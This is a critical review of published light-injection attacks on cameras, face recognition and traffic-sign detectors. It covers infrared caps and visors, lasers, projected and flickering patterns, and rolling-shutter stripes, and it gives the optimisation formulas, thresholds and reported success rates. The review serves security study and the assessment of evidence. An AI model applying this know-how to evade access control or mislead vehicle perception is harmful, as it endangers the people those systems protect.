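# Light-injection attacks on cameras and recognition systems

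## How a camera makes an image and where a false signal can enter

A light-injection attack adds light to a scene, or shines it into a lens, so that the camera records something that is not really there. Software that analyses the image, such as a face recognition system at an entrance or a sign detector in a car, can give a wrong result even though nobody has tampered with the camera or its files. Researchers have built such attacks using infrared lamps, lasers, projectors and flickering lights. People nearby often don't notice, because the light is near-infrared (just beyond visible red, at wavelengths of about 800 to 1,000 nanometres) or flickers too fast for the eye to see.

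The well-known *Poltergeist* attack (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses sound, so it does not belong in the lists of light-injection attacks where it often appears. Sound waves disturb the motion sensors in a camera's stabiliser, which then corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the picture.

Attacks with light and sound both depend on a gap between what a component is meant to measure and what it physically responds to. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) described this gap in microphones. A laser beam whose brightness follows a recorded voice makes a smart speaker's microphone produce a signal as if someone had spoken. A camera has several such gaps, one after another, which are easiest to find by following the light.

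### From the lens to the colour pixels

A lens focuses the light from each point of a scene onto one point of the sensor, and all later processing depends on that correspondence. But some light bounces between the glass surfaces and lands in the wrong place, as flare or as "ghosts", the pale blobs in photographs taken towards the sun. In *GhostImage* (2020), researchers aimed a projector at a camera to make a stop sign appear in its image, and the object detector YOLOv3 reported the sign as real. Earlier remote attacks on cameras had done little more than blind them. *GhostImage* also uses automatic exposure. A strong light makes the camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the real scene around the injected pattern.

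An ordinary camera also has an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor to block near-infrared light. The filter is needed because silicon responds to a wider range of wavelengths than the eye does, up to about 1,100 nanometres according to Park and Kang (2016), in *Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images*. With the filter in place, a consumer camera covers roughly 380 to 780 nanometres, the range that *An Acquisition Method for Visible and Near Infrared Images* gives for human sight. This step assumes that the sensor records what people see. Without the filter, that assumption fails even when there is no attacker. Many dyes are partly transparent to near-infrared, so a black fabric can appear bright in the image while black paper beside it stays dark.

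Infrared light is invisible to most people, but a few can see some of it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, asked 100 men and 100 women which infrared light they could perceive. Seven could see light at wavelengths above 780 nanometres, and none could see it above 900. The paper's attack mainly used 780 to 850 nanometres, because cameras respond more strongly there, so a few passers-by in a hundred might have noticed the light.

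It is harder to establish how many cameras lack the infrared-blocking filter. Surveillance cameras often need infrared to work at night. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, report that vehicle makers often leave the filter out because it costs money, weakens vision in low light and hampers the detection of lane markings. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, are more cautious, noting that manufacturers seldom disclose such details and naming only one production car, the Tesla Model 3. Both papers cite Wang and colleagues for that car, so they are not independent evidence about it. Chip designers are also working to make sensors respond better to infrared, and one prototype in *IR sensitivity enhancement of CMOS Image Sensor with diffractive light trapping pixels* improved sensitivity by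 75 per cent.

The grid of photodiodes behind the infrared-cut filter turns light into electric charge whatever its colour. To record colour, manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny filters. The usual arrangement is the Bayer pattern, which has one red, one blue and two green pixels in each block of four, according to *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 77 papers on camera security and robustness in autonomous vehicles. Some automotive sensors replace part of the mosaic with clear pixels.

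These colour filters separate visible light well and near-infrared badly. Park and Kang measured what gets through when the infrared-cut filter is missing. Between 700 and 800 nanometres the red, green and blue pixels respond differently. Above 800 nanometres their responses were practically identical, so infrared adds the same amount, δ, to all three:

R = R₀ + δ, G = G₀ + δ, B = B₀ + δ

Hue depends on the differences between the channels, so adding the same δ to each channel leaves it unchanged. Saturation falls, because it equals 1 − min(R, G, B)/I, where I is the average of the three values. For example, a brownish pixel with values 150, 90 and 60 has an average of 100 and a saturation of 0.4. Adding 100 to each channel raises the average to 200 and the smallest value to 160, which reduces the saturation to 0.2 and makes the pixel brighter and greyer.

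In most of the attack papers, an infrared lamp looks purple or magenta in the picture rather than white. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) compares photographs of one face with and without an infrared spot, and the blue channel gained almost three times as much as the green. Zimmer and colleagues saw the largest effect in red, and Sato and colleagues mention orange as a possible result, depending on how much infrared each colour filter lets through. White balance probably contributes too, since cameras commonly amplify red and blue more than green. The false colour therefore depends on the camera, and a pattern worked out for one model may appear different in images from another.

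### Exposure, readout and processing

Each photodiode collects charge for a set exposure time, and a control loop adjusts that time to keep the picture at a usable brightness. A very strong light fills the photodiodes to their limit and blinds the camera. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, point out that blinding is crude and easy to detect, because the whole picture changes suddenly and the exposure control reacts.

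A subtler attack breaks another assumption, that light stays steady while the camera takes an image. The effect depends on the shutter. With a global shutter, all rows of the sensor collect light over the same interval, so a brief flash brightens the whole image. With a rolling shutter, each row starts and stops a little later than the row above it, so only the rows collecting light at that moment record the flash, which appears as a bright band across the image. Dimmed LED lamps can cause the same bands in ordinary video. The exposures of neighbouring rows overlap, so it is practically impossible to hit a single row, and a longer exposure time widens the band.

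Rolling shutters are common because they are cheap. A global shutter on the usual type of sensor (CMOS) needs extra memory at the pixels, which Köhler and colleagues judge to be often uneconomical in consumer products. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) also reports that most consumer cameras use rolling shutters, and shows that a fast-changing coloured light on an object appears as coloured stripes in the photograph. A person looking at the object sees only the average of the flickering light.

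The readings then pass to the image signal processor, the hardware and software that turn them into a finished picture. Each pixel has measured only one colour, so the processor first estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which can spread a false value to the pixels around it. It then corrects colour and tone, removes noise, and often scales and compresses the result. The camera also uses the picture to set the exposure and gain of later images, so injected light can affect frames after the one it fell on. Manufacturers rarely publish the details, so outsiders have to treat much of this stage as a black box. By 2024 Kühr and colleagues had found no security research aimed explicitly at the processing steps on the sensor chip.

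HDR fusion is one such processing step, done on the chip in some cameras and in the image signal processor in others. The camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them, using the short ones for bright areas and the long ones for shadows. This works only if the lighting stays the same across the exposures. Pulsed light can contaminate one exposure more than another, and *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) reports that the added light sometimes makes the finished picture darker. The attack does not apply to newer sensors that capture the bright and dark versions at the same moment.

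Many cameras also have a stabiliser, which may shift the lens or the sensor, move the whole camera in a mount, or correct the picture in software. The stabilisers relevant here depend on accurate motion readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes. Poltergeist falsifies those readings without adding any light to the picture.

### What recognition software does with the picture

A face recognition system works in several steps. It finds a face in the picture, locates landmarks such as the eyes and lips, and uses them to crop and centre the face. A neural network then computes a face embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. Last, the system compares this list with a stored one and accepts the two as the same person if the distance between them is small enough. Zhou and colleagues attacked FaceNet, a Google model from 2015, where the distance is

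D(a, b) = ‖f(a) − f(b)‖²

with f(a) the embedding of photograph a. They used a threshold of 1.242: two photographs below it count as one person, two photographs above it as different people. A system that searches video for a wanted person uses the same embeddings but looks for the nearest stored face.

An attacker can try to dodge recognition or to impersonate someone else. Dodging means preventing the system from finding or recognising the attacker's face. It works if the landmark step returns nothing, leaving no embedding to compare, or if the distance to the attacker's stored photograph rises above the threshold. Impersonation means making the system accept the attacker's face as a particular other person's. This is harder because the face must still pass the early steps and its embedding must be close to that person's.

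An object detector outputs a box, a class (such as "car" or "stop sign") and a confidence score for each object it finds. A single-stage traffic-sign system uses one network to find signs and identify their type. A two-stage system uses a detector to find and crop anything that looks like a sign, then a separate classifier to identify its type. The two-stage design works better when there are hundreds of sign types, but a patch of injected light may mislead its classifier without affecting its detector.

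Ji and colleagues sort the possible errors into three types: hiding, where the detector misses an object; creating, where it reports an object that is absent; and altering, where it gives an object the wrong class. They illustrated all three by blurring road photographs in an image editor. YOLOv3 detected one car with a confidence of 0.997 before blurring but missed it at medium blur. Blurring also made it report a person (0.902) where there was no object of interest and classify another car as a bus (0.99).

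YOLOv3 and FaceNet are old models, so results on them show how those networks failed but are weak evidence about recognition software in current products. Findings about silicon, filters and row-by-row readout stay relevant longer, provided manufacturers keep building cameras that way.

### What the attacker knows and where the light goes

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a trained model err. The attacker looks for the change r to the original image x that minimizes J(f(x + r), y), where f is the model, y is the output the attacker wants, and J measures how far the model's output is from y. A digital attack can alter any pixel, but a physical one has to make the change with something in the world, such as a sticker or a spot of light, and the change has to keep working as distance, angle and daylight vary. Infrared spots can be adjusted only in position, size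 and brightness, so the attacker has far fewer possible changes to choose from.

The search is easiest in a white-box setting, where the attacker knows the inner workings of the model and can calculate which change helps most. Zhou and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many developers build published, pre-trained networks into their products. In a black-box setting the attacker lacks that knowledge, but papers use the term for different situations. In some, the attacker can submit images and read the scores, which is enough for a search by trial and error, while in others the attacker gets no response at all.

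| Study | Where the attacker directs the signal | What the attacker knows or sees |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Infrared on the attacker's own face | White-box: an identical copy of the model |
| Sato and colleagues | Infrared laser on a traffic sign | Black-box: results and scores from similar models |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Infrared pattern on a traffic sign | Black-box: output probabilities |
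| Köhler and colleagues | Laser at the lens | Black-box: no feedback of any kind |
| Domeke and colleagues | Pulsed light at the lens | Nothing about the model; the target is the picture itself |
| Ji and colleagues | Sound at the stabiliser's motion sensors | Black-box: classes and confidence scores |

The attacks available to an attacker depend on feedback from the system. Köhler and colleagues had none, so they could not choose which object their bands would cover. Zimmer and colleagues could use the classifier's scores to attempt targeted attacks, in which the classifier must output one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The difference matters on the road, because a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit is more dangerous than one that reads it as a random sign.

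Where the light lands matters as much. Light aimed at the lens reaches the sensor directly, but keeping the beam on the camera is difficult when the camera is on a moving car. Light aimed at the face or object itself avoids this tracking problem, since a road sign stays put and a lamp on a cap moves with its wearer. However, that light reaches the camera only by reflection and has to compete with daylight. Sato and colleagues chose a laser because its beam stays narrow. They report a power roughly a thousandth of what Wang and colleagues needed with LEDs aimed at a car's camera, although the two attacks had different goals. Light can also fall on a nearby surface. Köhler and colleagues cite work in which cameras recognised figures projected onto the road as real obstacles. A driver who is paying attention can see such projections too.

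### Computed, simulated or live

The studies include trials with volunteers, measurements on single cameras, drives past doctored signs, tests of commercial products, comparisons with printed or wearable attacks, and tests of defences. It matters whether each result was computed, simulated on recorded images, or obtained live with a real signal, camera and face or object.

A single paper can include both physical and simulated attacks. The best-known figure in *Invisible Mask*, a success rate of over 70 per cent for impersonation, comes from a simulation in which an algorithm added modelled light spots to photographs of three attackers. The rate holds only for victims whose embeddings were already close to the attacker's. The live impersonation trial had one volunteer and four target faces. Köhler and colleagues shone a real laser into seven cameras, but partly simulated the attack on recorded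 video for their broad test of object detectors. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates the sound attack on stabilisers entirely in software, using a mathematical function to distort the frames.

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) tested radio-wave interference using photographs of 50 people, shown on a laptop screen and recaptured with a phone. The interference and the camera were real, but the faces were flat, still and evenly lit. Other laboratories can easily repeat this test, but it leaves out how people move in front of a camera.

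Live tests also differ in speed. Domeke and colleagues kept their outdoor driver-assistance test stationary. Sato and colleagues drove past their signs at up to 13 kilometres an hour, and Zimmer and colleagues at up to 30, which is slower than most traffic.

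## Trials of infrared LEDs against face recognition

*Privacy Visor* (Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen, 2013) describes one of the earliest infrared wearables designed to protect privacy, a pair of goggles built at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Near-infrared LEDs around the eyes and nose shine outwards at the camera. The researchers built the goggles because photo-sharing sites and image search had made it possible to identify someone who happened to be in the background of a stranger's picture.

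Five years later, *Invisible Mask* used a cap whose LEDs shine on the wearer's own face instead of at the camera. Spots of light on the skin can in principle be used to impersonate someone as well as to hide a face, whereas glare from a visor can only hide it.

### The Privacy Visor

The visor attacks face detection, the step before recognition. Its target was the Viola-Jones method, then the most common detector, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a picture. For each pair of rectangles it calculates

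h = s(r₁) − s(r₂)

where s(r₁) is the average brightness of an area that is normally light in a face, such as the nose, and s(r₂) is the average of an area that is normally dark, such as the eyes. Suppose the nose averages 140 and the eyes 60. The difference is 80, as one would expect of a face. If the LEDs raise the eyes to 200, the difference becomes −60 and the pattern is gone. The detector makes many such comparisons in stages and drops an area as soon as one stage rejects it, so the light doesn't have to spoil all of them.

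The researchers photographed ten people from the front and from 10 and 20 degrees to the side, at distances of 1 to 20 metres. They took each picture without the visor, with the visor switched off, and with it switched on. Without the visor or with it off, the detector found all ten faces from the front at every distance below 16 metres, and from 20 degrees to the side at every distance below 11 metres. With the LEDs on, it found no face at any distance or angle.

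The test with the visor switched off is a useful control because it shows that the light, rather than the goggles, defeated the detector. *Privacy Protection Techniques Using Differences in Human and Device Sensitivity* (Echizen, 2012) also reports that Google's Picasa photo software still recognised a person wearing each of five kinds of sunglasses.

Other parts of the experiment's design favoured the visor. The room was dim, at 67.5 lux, so the LEDs had little visible light to compete with, and the researchers used only one camera and one detector. The choice of detector matters most today. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the attack pictures from the visor paper through two neural-network detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, and both found the faces. This was a small check that did not retest the visor itself, but the pictures were the inventors' own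 examples of success. The visor result is therefore out of date for detection software.

Echizen later stopped using LEDs. CIO's *How Japan's Privacy Visor fools face-recognition cameras* describes a version without a battery, in which an angled white plastic sheet reflects surrounding light towards the camera and brightens the area around the eyes.

### Dodging with light on the face

Zhou and colleagues first tried to stop the software from finding a face at all by shining enough infrared light on the wearer's face to make the landmark step fail. One experimenter wore the cap in front of a camera for five seconds, turning his head as much as possible. The landmark tool found no face in any frame.

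The paper reports this as a success rate of 100 per cent. That figure comes from a single five-second clip of one person, filmed with one camera, and the frames are too similar to count as separate trials. The head movement makes the test harder than a still photograph would. According to the paper, a wearer outdoors may need more and stronger LEDs.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also dispute the word "dodging". They would call this result denial of service, since the system finds no face, and use "dodging" only when the system finds a face but fails to match it to the right person. The distinction matters at entrance gates that open only after the system has detected a face and checked that it is not on a block list, because a person with no detectable face can't get in. A camera that searches a crowd for a wanted person has no such requirement, so the cap would be enough to avoid being recognized.

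### How the impersonation method works

For impersonation the attacker has to know where to put the light. Zhou and colleagues calculated this from two photographs, one of the attacker and one of the intended victim. They modelled each infrared spot as a Gaussian, a round patch that is brightest in the middle and fades smoothly towards the edge:

b = s · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is a pixel's distance from the centre of the spot, s is the brightness at the centre and σ sets the spot's size. Two more parameters, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the centre, set its position. Every simulated spot has the same purple tint, which the researchers measured on a real face, with red, green and blue in the ratio 0.085 to 0.053 to 0.152.

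The simulated picture is the attacker's photograph plus all the spots:

I = I₀ + a · c · (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅)

where I₀ is the original photograph, c the tint and a the overall strength of the light. Five spots with four numbers each, plus a, make 21 variables. An optimiser computes the embedding of the simulated picture, measures its distance from the victim's embedding, and changes the 21 variables in whatever direction reduces that distance. It succeeds if the distance falls below FaceNet's threshold of 1.242.

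The attack could adjust only twenty-one values, whereas a digital attack on a colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels can alter 76,800. Zhou and colleagues give this small number as the main reason their success rate was lower than in earlier work, but they also believe it made small errors matter less when a person tried to reproduce the spots with real lamps.

### The live trial

To choose victims for the live trial, the researchers compared a photograph of their experimenter with every picture in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of about 13,000 photographs of 5,749 people. They kept only pictures whose FaceNet distance from the experimenter's photograph was between 1.242 and 1.4, meaning that FaceNet could tell the two people apart, but not by much. They picked four of these people at random. The experimenter had up to ten minutes per victim to match the computed pattern with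 the cap, and in all four cases the distance ended below the threshold.

This shows that real infrared light can push a real face across FaceNet's decision boundary, but it is weaker evidence that the calculated patterns are accurate. The experimenter matched the calculation as well as he could, then kept adjusting the lamps by hand while watching the distance change. In at least one case the match alone was not enough. Some final distances were lower than the optimiser had predicted, so part of the success came from trial and error with the live reading. An attacker at a real entrance would need a private copy of the same model to practise on.

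In a related criticism, Wang, Liu and colleagues find little resemblance between the simulated pictures and the photographs of the live attack, and note that nobody validated the large simulation with live attacks. They also call the four impersonations untargeted, which seems too harsh because each attempt was aimed at one particular face, though the researchers had drawn that face from a favourable group.

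### What the 70 per cent measures

The figure of over 70 per cent comes from a simulation in which Zhou and colleagues paired each of the three attackers' photographs with the LFW photographs. They left out pairs that FaceNet already confused and pairs more than 1.7 apart, and sorted the rest into three groups by original distance. The table gives the share of pairs for which the optimiser found a pattern that brought the distance below the threshold.

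| Original distance | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 74.73% | 75.97% | 73.09% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 48.07% | 46.82% | 46.76% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 14.17% | 19.03% | 19.45% |

On average the light reduced the distance by about 0.23, almost the same for each attacker. That reduction brings a pair that starts at 1.40 down to 1.17, below the threshold of 1.242, so FaceNet accepts the attacker as the victim. If the pair starts at 1.60, the distance only falls to 1.37, and FaceNet still classifies them as two people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can expect to succeed when the original distance is below about 1.45.

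The shift varied a lot between pairs, though. About a quarter of the closest pairs failed, and between 14 and 19 per cent of the farthest succeeded. If every pair had moved by the average of 0.23, all of the closest would have succeeded and none of the farthest. So an attacker can't tell from the original distance alone whether the attack would work on a given victim, though running the simulation would give a better idea.

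Some press coverage presented the 70 per cent figure as a success rate against cameras. Digital Trends reported that in a demo the researchers had fooled facial-recognition cameras "with more than 70 percent accuracy", but the figure came from an experiment that used computed images and no camera. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop LED projection attack causing false positives with facial recognition* was closer to the paper. It reported that infrared light could be used to impersonate another person, which is true of the four live cases.

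### Skin and eyes

Zhou and colleagues kept the live trial small because they feared harming volunteers. They estimated the strength of the light on the skin by dividing the light output of an LED by the area of the spot:

E = ηP / πr²

where P is the electrical power, η the share of it that becomes light and r the radius of the spot. The result was about 2,100 watts per square metre, roughly 50 per cent more than the 1,413 that they give for sunlight. That sunlight figure applies above the atmosphere. Full sun at ground level delivers about 1,000, so the lamps would be about twice as strong as the sunlight people actually experience, though only over small patches of the face.

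The paper compares the danger to sunburn, but ultraviolet light causes sunburn, and these LEDs emit near-infrared. The more plausible risk is heat, particularly in the eyes, because people don't blink or look away from light they can't see. Wang, Liu and colleagues' main safety objection is the risk to the eyes, which are only about three inches from the LEDs. They say their own device, a laser mounted in glasses and pointed away from the wearer, has been proven safe.

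It is unclear how serious the risk is. Zhou and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether long exposure would injure an attacker and that physicians would have to determine this. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) claims that the infrared attack "will cause serious health problems". The evidence for that is thin, because Zhou and colleagues calculated the exposure and did not report any injury. Still, as a precaution, their experimenter rested for five minutes after every minute under the lamps. Someone trying to cross a city without being found by its cameras would need to keep the lamps on for far longer than a minute.

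### An attempt to rebuild the cap

Frearson and Nguyen (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*, began building a similar infrared hat but abandoned it. The built-in camera of a MacBook Pro has an infrared-cut filter, so the infrared spots showed up only in dim light. Even in complete darkness, the light hardly reached below the wearer's nose, so the hat could alter mainly the forehead.

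The hat also had inconsistent effects on the software. In the first photograph, switching the hat on lowered a face detector's confidence by 24.65 per cent but raised FaceNet's confidence in recognising the wearer by 15.45 per cent. The researchers then used a search program to position the spots. With the hat on, the detector still found the face with over 99 per cent confidence from the front and both sides. FaceNet's confidence in the wearer's identity rose from 43 to 48 per cent in the front view and from 24 to 56 per cent in the left view. In the right view, it was only 6 per cent with the hat on.

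This was only a partial test of whether *Invisible Mask* replicates. The search program selected positions that would confuse the detector, which might also impair recognition, whereas Zhou and colleagues had optimised their impersonation patterns against the recognition model. The filter also weakened the light. Even so, the large gap between this result and the earlier 100 per cent dodging figure suggests that the earlier result depended on the camera, the lamps and the landmark tool.

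Movement is another problem for all these trials. Frearson and Nguyen compared photographs of the same person without any added light and found that a slight change of position lowered FaceNet's confidence by about 20 per cent from the front, 9 per cent from the left and 2 per cent from the right. A drop of 20 per cent after switching on a lamp may therefore be due to movement alone. A convincing trial would include many photographs in each condition and report how much the results vary, but Zhou and colleagues give only one final distance for each victim. Frearson and Nguyen also report that the *Invisible Mask* method was less reliable when the attacker's face was moving. Turning the head changes the angle at which the camera sees the face and the spots on it.

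In the end they replaced the hat with a visible laser pointer, giving up invisibility for a spot that was easier to control.

### Do infrared-cut filters stop the attack?

Zhou and colleagues argued that infrared filters would not prevent the attack. They checked the cameras on the phones and laptops around them, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s and the camera of a MacBook Pro, and found them all sensitive to infrared. They considered filters too expensive for ordinary cameras and unsuitable for surveillance cameras, which use infrared at night.

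Later papers on face recognition take the opposite view. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* says that infrared-cut filters easily remove the added light. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, say the same of modern devices that have these filters. Both make this claim while presenting visible-light attacks as an improvement, and neither supports it there with a measurement.

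The MacBook Pro helps to explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found that its camera could record infrared, and Frearson and Nguyen found that it did so only in dim light. These findings can both be true, because a filter that blocks most near-infrared still lets a little through, which is enough to show a bright LED in a test but may be too little to change a face in a well-lit room. Frearson and Nguyen thought that the filter stopped working below a certain light level. A fixed filter with a small leak would produce much the same result, since the camera lengthens its exposure in the dark and there is less visible light to drown out the spots. To settle the matter, someone would have to measure how much infrared gets through each camera's filter and compare it with the visible light on a face, because knowing that a camera has a filter or can detect some infrared is not enough.

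*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which the team tried 50 disguise ideas on themselves, using a laptop camera, an external camera and open-source recognition software. One disguise, a pair of glasses with infrared LEDs pointed at the camera, failed in daylight with one of the cameras. That camera may have had a stronger infrared filter, though daylight alone makes any lamp less effective. The team's later trials with 39 participants did not test infrared, because they had already replaced the infrared LEDs with visible light. The infrared version needed too many wires and a bulky battery.

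*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that many surveillance cameras keep the infrared-blocking filter in place during the day and disable it at night, when they light the scene with infrared LEDs around the lens. For such a camera, the conclusions of the later papers probably hold during the day and those of Zhou and colleagues at night. The night-time case still differs from the one in *Invisible Mask*, because the attacker's spots have to compete with the camera's own infrared light. An infrared picture also usually has no colour, so a calculation based on purple spots in a colour photograph would have to be redone.

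Some face recognition systems rely on infrared, so they cannot filter it out. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes an attack on such systems that uses patches of infrared-absorbing ink, and reports an average success rate of 82.46 per cent in physical tests. Apple's Face ID also lights the face with infrared, so a phone can have one camera that filters out infrared and another that depends on it. Techlicious reports that one brand of glasses blocks around 80 per cent of infrared light and that the news site 404 Media tested a pair against Face ID. The ink and the glasses remove infrared from the picture instead of adding it, so they are not light-injection attacks.

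Nobody seems to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' informal survey with recent phones, or published a comparable one for surveillance cameras. The iPhone 6s came out in 2015, so their finding is weak evidence about the phones people carry now.

### Results on later face models

The closest thing to a follow-up on face recognition is the work of Wang, Liu and colleagues, who went back to aiming light at the camera, as the visor did. They used a small laser instead of LEDs, with the attacker standing 20 to 60 centimetres from the lens, as at an entrance terminal. The lens turns the beam into a pattern of rings with a bright centre, which blurs or hides part of the face. As the laser gets stronger, the system tends first to match the wrong person, then to find no match, and finally to detect no face.

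Preliminary tests showed how hard it is to get a particular result without calculating it first. Five attackers tried to avoid recognition by FaceNet at 190 laser strengths, of which only 18 worked on average. Fifteen attackers tried to impersonate five targets at all 190 strengths, making 2,850 attempts per target. The successes numbered 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0, a total of 45 in 14,250 attempts, or about 0.3 per cent. Because the targets were chosen at random, unlike the four in *Invisible Mask*, this result gives a better idea of an attacker's chances against an arbitrary person.

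An attacker who doesn't mind whom they impersonate is much more likely to succeed. In live tests against a database of 1,000 people, all 15 attackers passed as at least one person in it. The system used MTCNN to detect faces and Facebook's DeepFace model to recognise them. A larger database gives each attacker more chances of a close match, so a building with thousands of authorised people is more exposed to this kind of error than a phone with one owner.

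Wang, Liu and colleagues then used a simulation to select promising laser strengths and, for impersonation, the attackers most likely to match a target. They cite, as an example, a success rate of 80 per cent within eight seconds using this method. Like the 70 per cent in *Invisible Mask*, the figure depends on selection before the attack, so it does not measure the chance that a random person could pass as a random target.

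The models are newer than those in the visor trial, and the paper calls them state of the art, but they include FaceNet from 2015 and ArcFace from 2019. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note that attack researchers generally lag behind and still test classic models. They also judge infrared better suited to dodging than to impersonation, because a few separate spots can disrupt a face more easily than they can reproduce the continuous shape of someone else's. The live results so far fit that judgment, though all of them come from models released before 2025. There seems to be no published retest of the infrared cap on a current face recognition model.

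## Trials of visible light against face recognition

Researchers turned from infrared to visible light mainly because a camera can't filter out visible light without losing the picture, and partly because they worried that infrared lamps could harm the people wearing them. But bystanders can see visible light too, as with the laser pointer that Frearson and Nguyen ended up using. Some later attacks hide the light by making it flicker faster than the eye can follow. Others leave it visible, so they would work only where nobody is watching the camera.

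### Hiding a pattern in fast flicker

In *VLA*, Shen, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a projector to alternate two images on the attacker's face, one carrying the misleading pattern and the other concealing it. This works best when one image is bright where the other is dark. For example, if the first image adds 60 units of red light to the left cheek and 20 to the right, and the second does the reverse, each cheek gets an average of 40 units and a bystander sees an even reddish tint.

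A camera with a short exposure can record one image without the other. At 120 images a second, each image lasts 8.3 milliseconds (ms). A 2 ms exposure falls wholly within one image if it starts during that image's first 6.3 ms. If the camera and projector run independently, about three in four exposures will fall within one image. Half of these record the concealing image, so 38 per cent of pictures show only the misleading pattern. An exposure of 16.7 ms would record both images equally and show the same even tint that a person sees.

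With a rolling shutter, even a short exposure can mix two projected images, because the camera may record the forehead during one and the chin during the next. Cameras shorten their exposure in bright rooms, which helps the attacker, but bright light also washes out the projection.

*Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* reports a success rate of over 85 per cent for Shen and colleagues' attack against FaceNet on real faces. The figure doesn't separate dodging from impersonation, though Wang, Zhou and colleagues list the attack under impersonation. It calls for some caution, because the same comparison gives over 77 per cent on real faces for *Invisible Mask*, whose large impersonation trial used simulated light.

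It is also unclear how well the flicker hides the pattern. According to the LED paper, two images blend for a viewer once they change more than 25 times a second. That seems too low for bright light, since a lamp flashing 25 times a second visibly flickers. The paper's limit for its own lamp is 200 flickers a second, a figure taken from earlier research on human vision. At 120 images a second, a pair of images repeats 60 times a second, which is between the two limits.

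### Stripes from a room lamp

The LED paper's own attack uses an LED lamp instead of a projector. The lamp lights the scene and switches on and off hundreds or thousands of times a second, which a camera with a rolling shutter records as bright and dark stripes across the face. The dark stripes remove detail from the picture, whereas infrared spots add light to it.

Wide stripes can hide the eyes or nose, so the software finds no face. Narrow stripes leave the face detectable but cover its fine features and add the same false edges to every face. As a result, different people look more alike to the software, according to *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023), a survey by the same group.

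The researchers photographed three volunteers with a phone held 18 to 28 centimetres from their faces. In the dodging tests, the detectors MTCNN and RetinaFace missed the face in every picture taken under wide stripes. A third detector, Dlib, missed it in 93 to 98 per cent of them, and its miss rate was lowest at the greatest distance and the fastest flicker.

The paper uses "dodging" for a different test, in which the software compared striped pictures of two people. The attack succeeded if the software accepted them as the same person, which is closer to impersonation. FaceNet made this mistake every time. With the narrower of two stripe widths, Dlib's recognition model made it 89 per cent of the time and ArcFace 69 per cent. With the wider stripes, both rates rose to 100 per cent at the closest distance, though Dlib's fell to about 90 per cent farther away.

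These percentages come from many photographs of the same three pairs of people, because there were only three volunteers. An attacker would also need to control the lamp both when the victim enrols and during the attack, because both pictures need stripes. The paper states this assumption but reports no test of a striped face against a clean stored photograph, the comparison an ordinary intruder would face.

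The researchers set the exposure time to 0.25 ms, which also favoured the attack because cameras normally use far longer exposures indoors. Their slowest flicker had 500 cycles a second, or 2 ms per cycle. With an exposure of 10 ms, each row would collect light over five full cycles, so every row would receive the same amount and the stripes would disappear. The researchers report that the attack still worked with window light and ordinary lamps in the room, but they give no success rates for that test.

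A lamp at enrolment can also plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular pattern triggers later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, used a flickering LED to put coloured stripes into the victim's enrolment photographs. The system then associates the stripes with the victim, so an attacker standing under the same light may pass as that person. The best success rate was 88 per cent in simulation and 40 per cent with real light, allowing up to three attempts. If the attempts were independent, each one with real light would succeed about 16 per cent of the time, so a system that called a guard after one failure would stop most of these attackers.

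### Projecting a pattern in plain view

*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest live trial of this kind, with 50 people. The researchers did not try to hide the light. A projector cast a computed pattern onto each person's face in a room with fixed lighting, while a webcam recorded the face for about 30 seconds.

The researchers asked people to move their heads naturally, so the pattern had to work even when it shifted on the face. They computed it from an average of altered copies of the attacker's photograph:

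x̄ = w₀x + w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + …

Here x is the original photograph, each T is a change such as a shift, rotation or resizing, and the weights w add up to 1. A program then searched for the pattern that, when added to x̄ and x, brought the face embedding closest to the victim's. Testing the pattern on every altered copy separately would be more exact but too slow for a live attack.

The researchers had white-box access to FaceNet and SphereFace. They attacked an unnamed commercial system with patterns computed for FaceNet, hoping the patterns would cause the same error there.

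| Task | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate Taylor Swift, Michael Phelps or Albert Einstein | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | No result given |
| Impersonate one of the five most similar faces in LFW | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | No result given |
| Dodge recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

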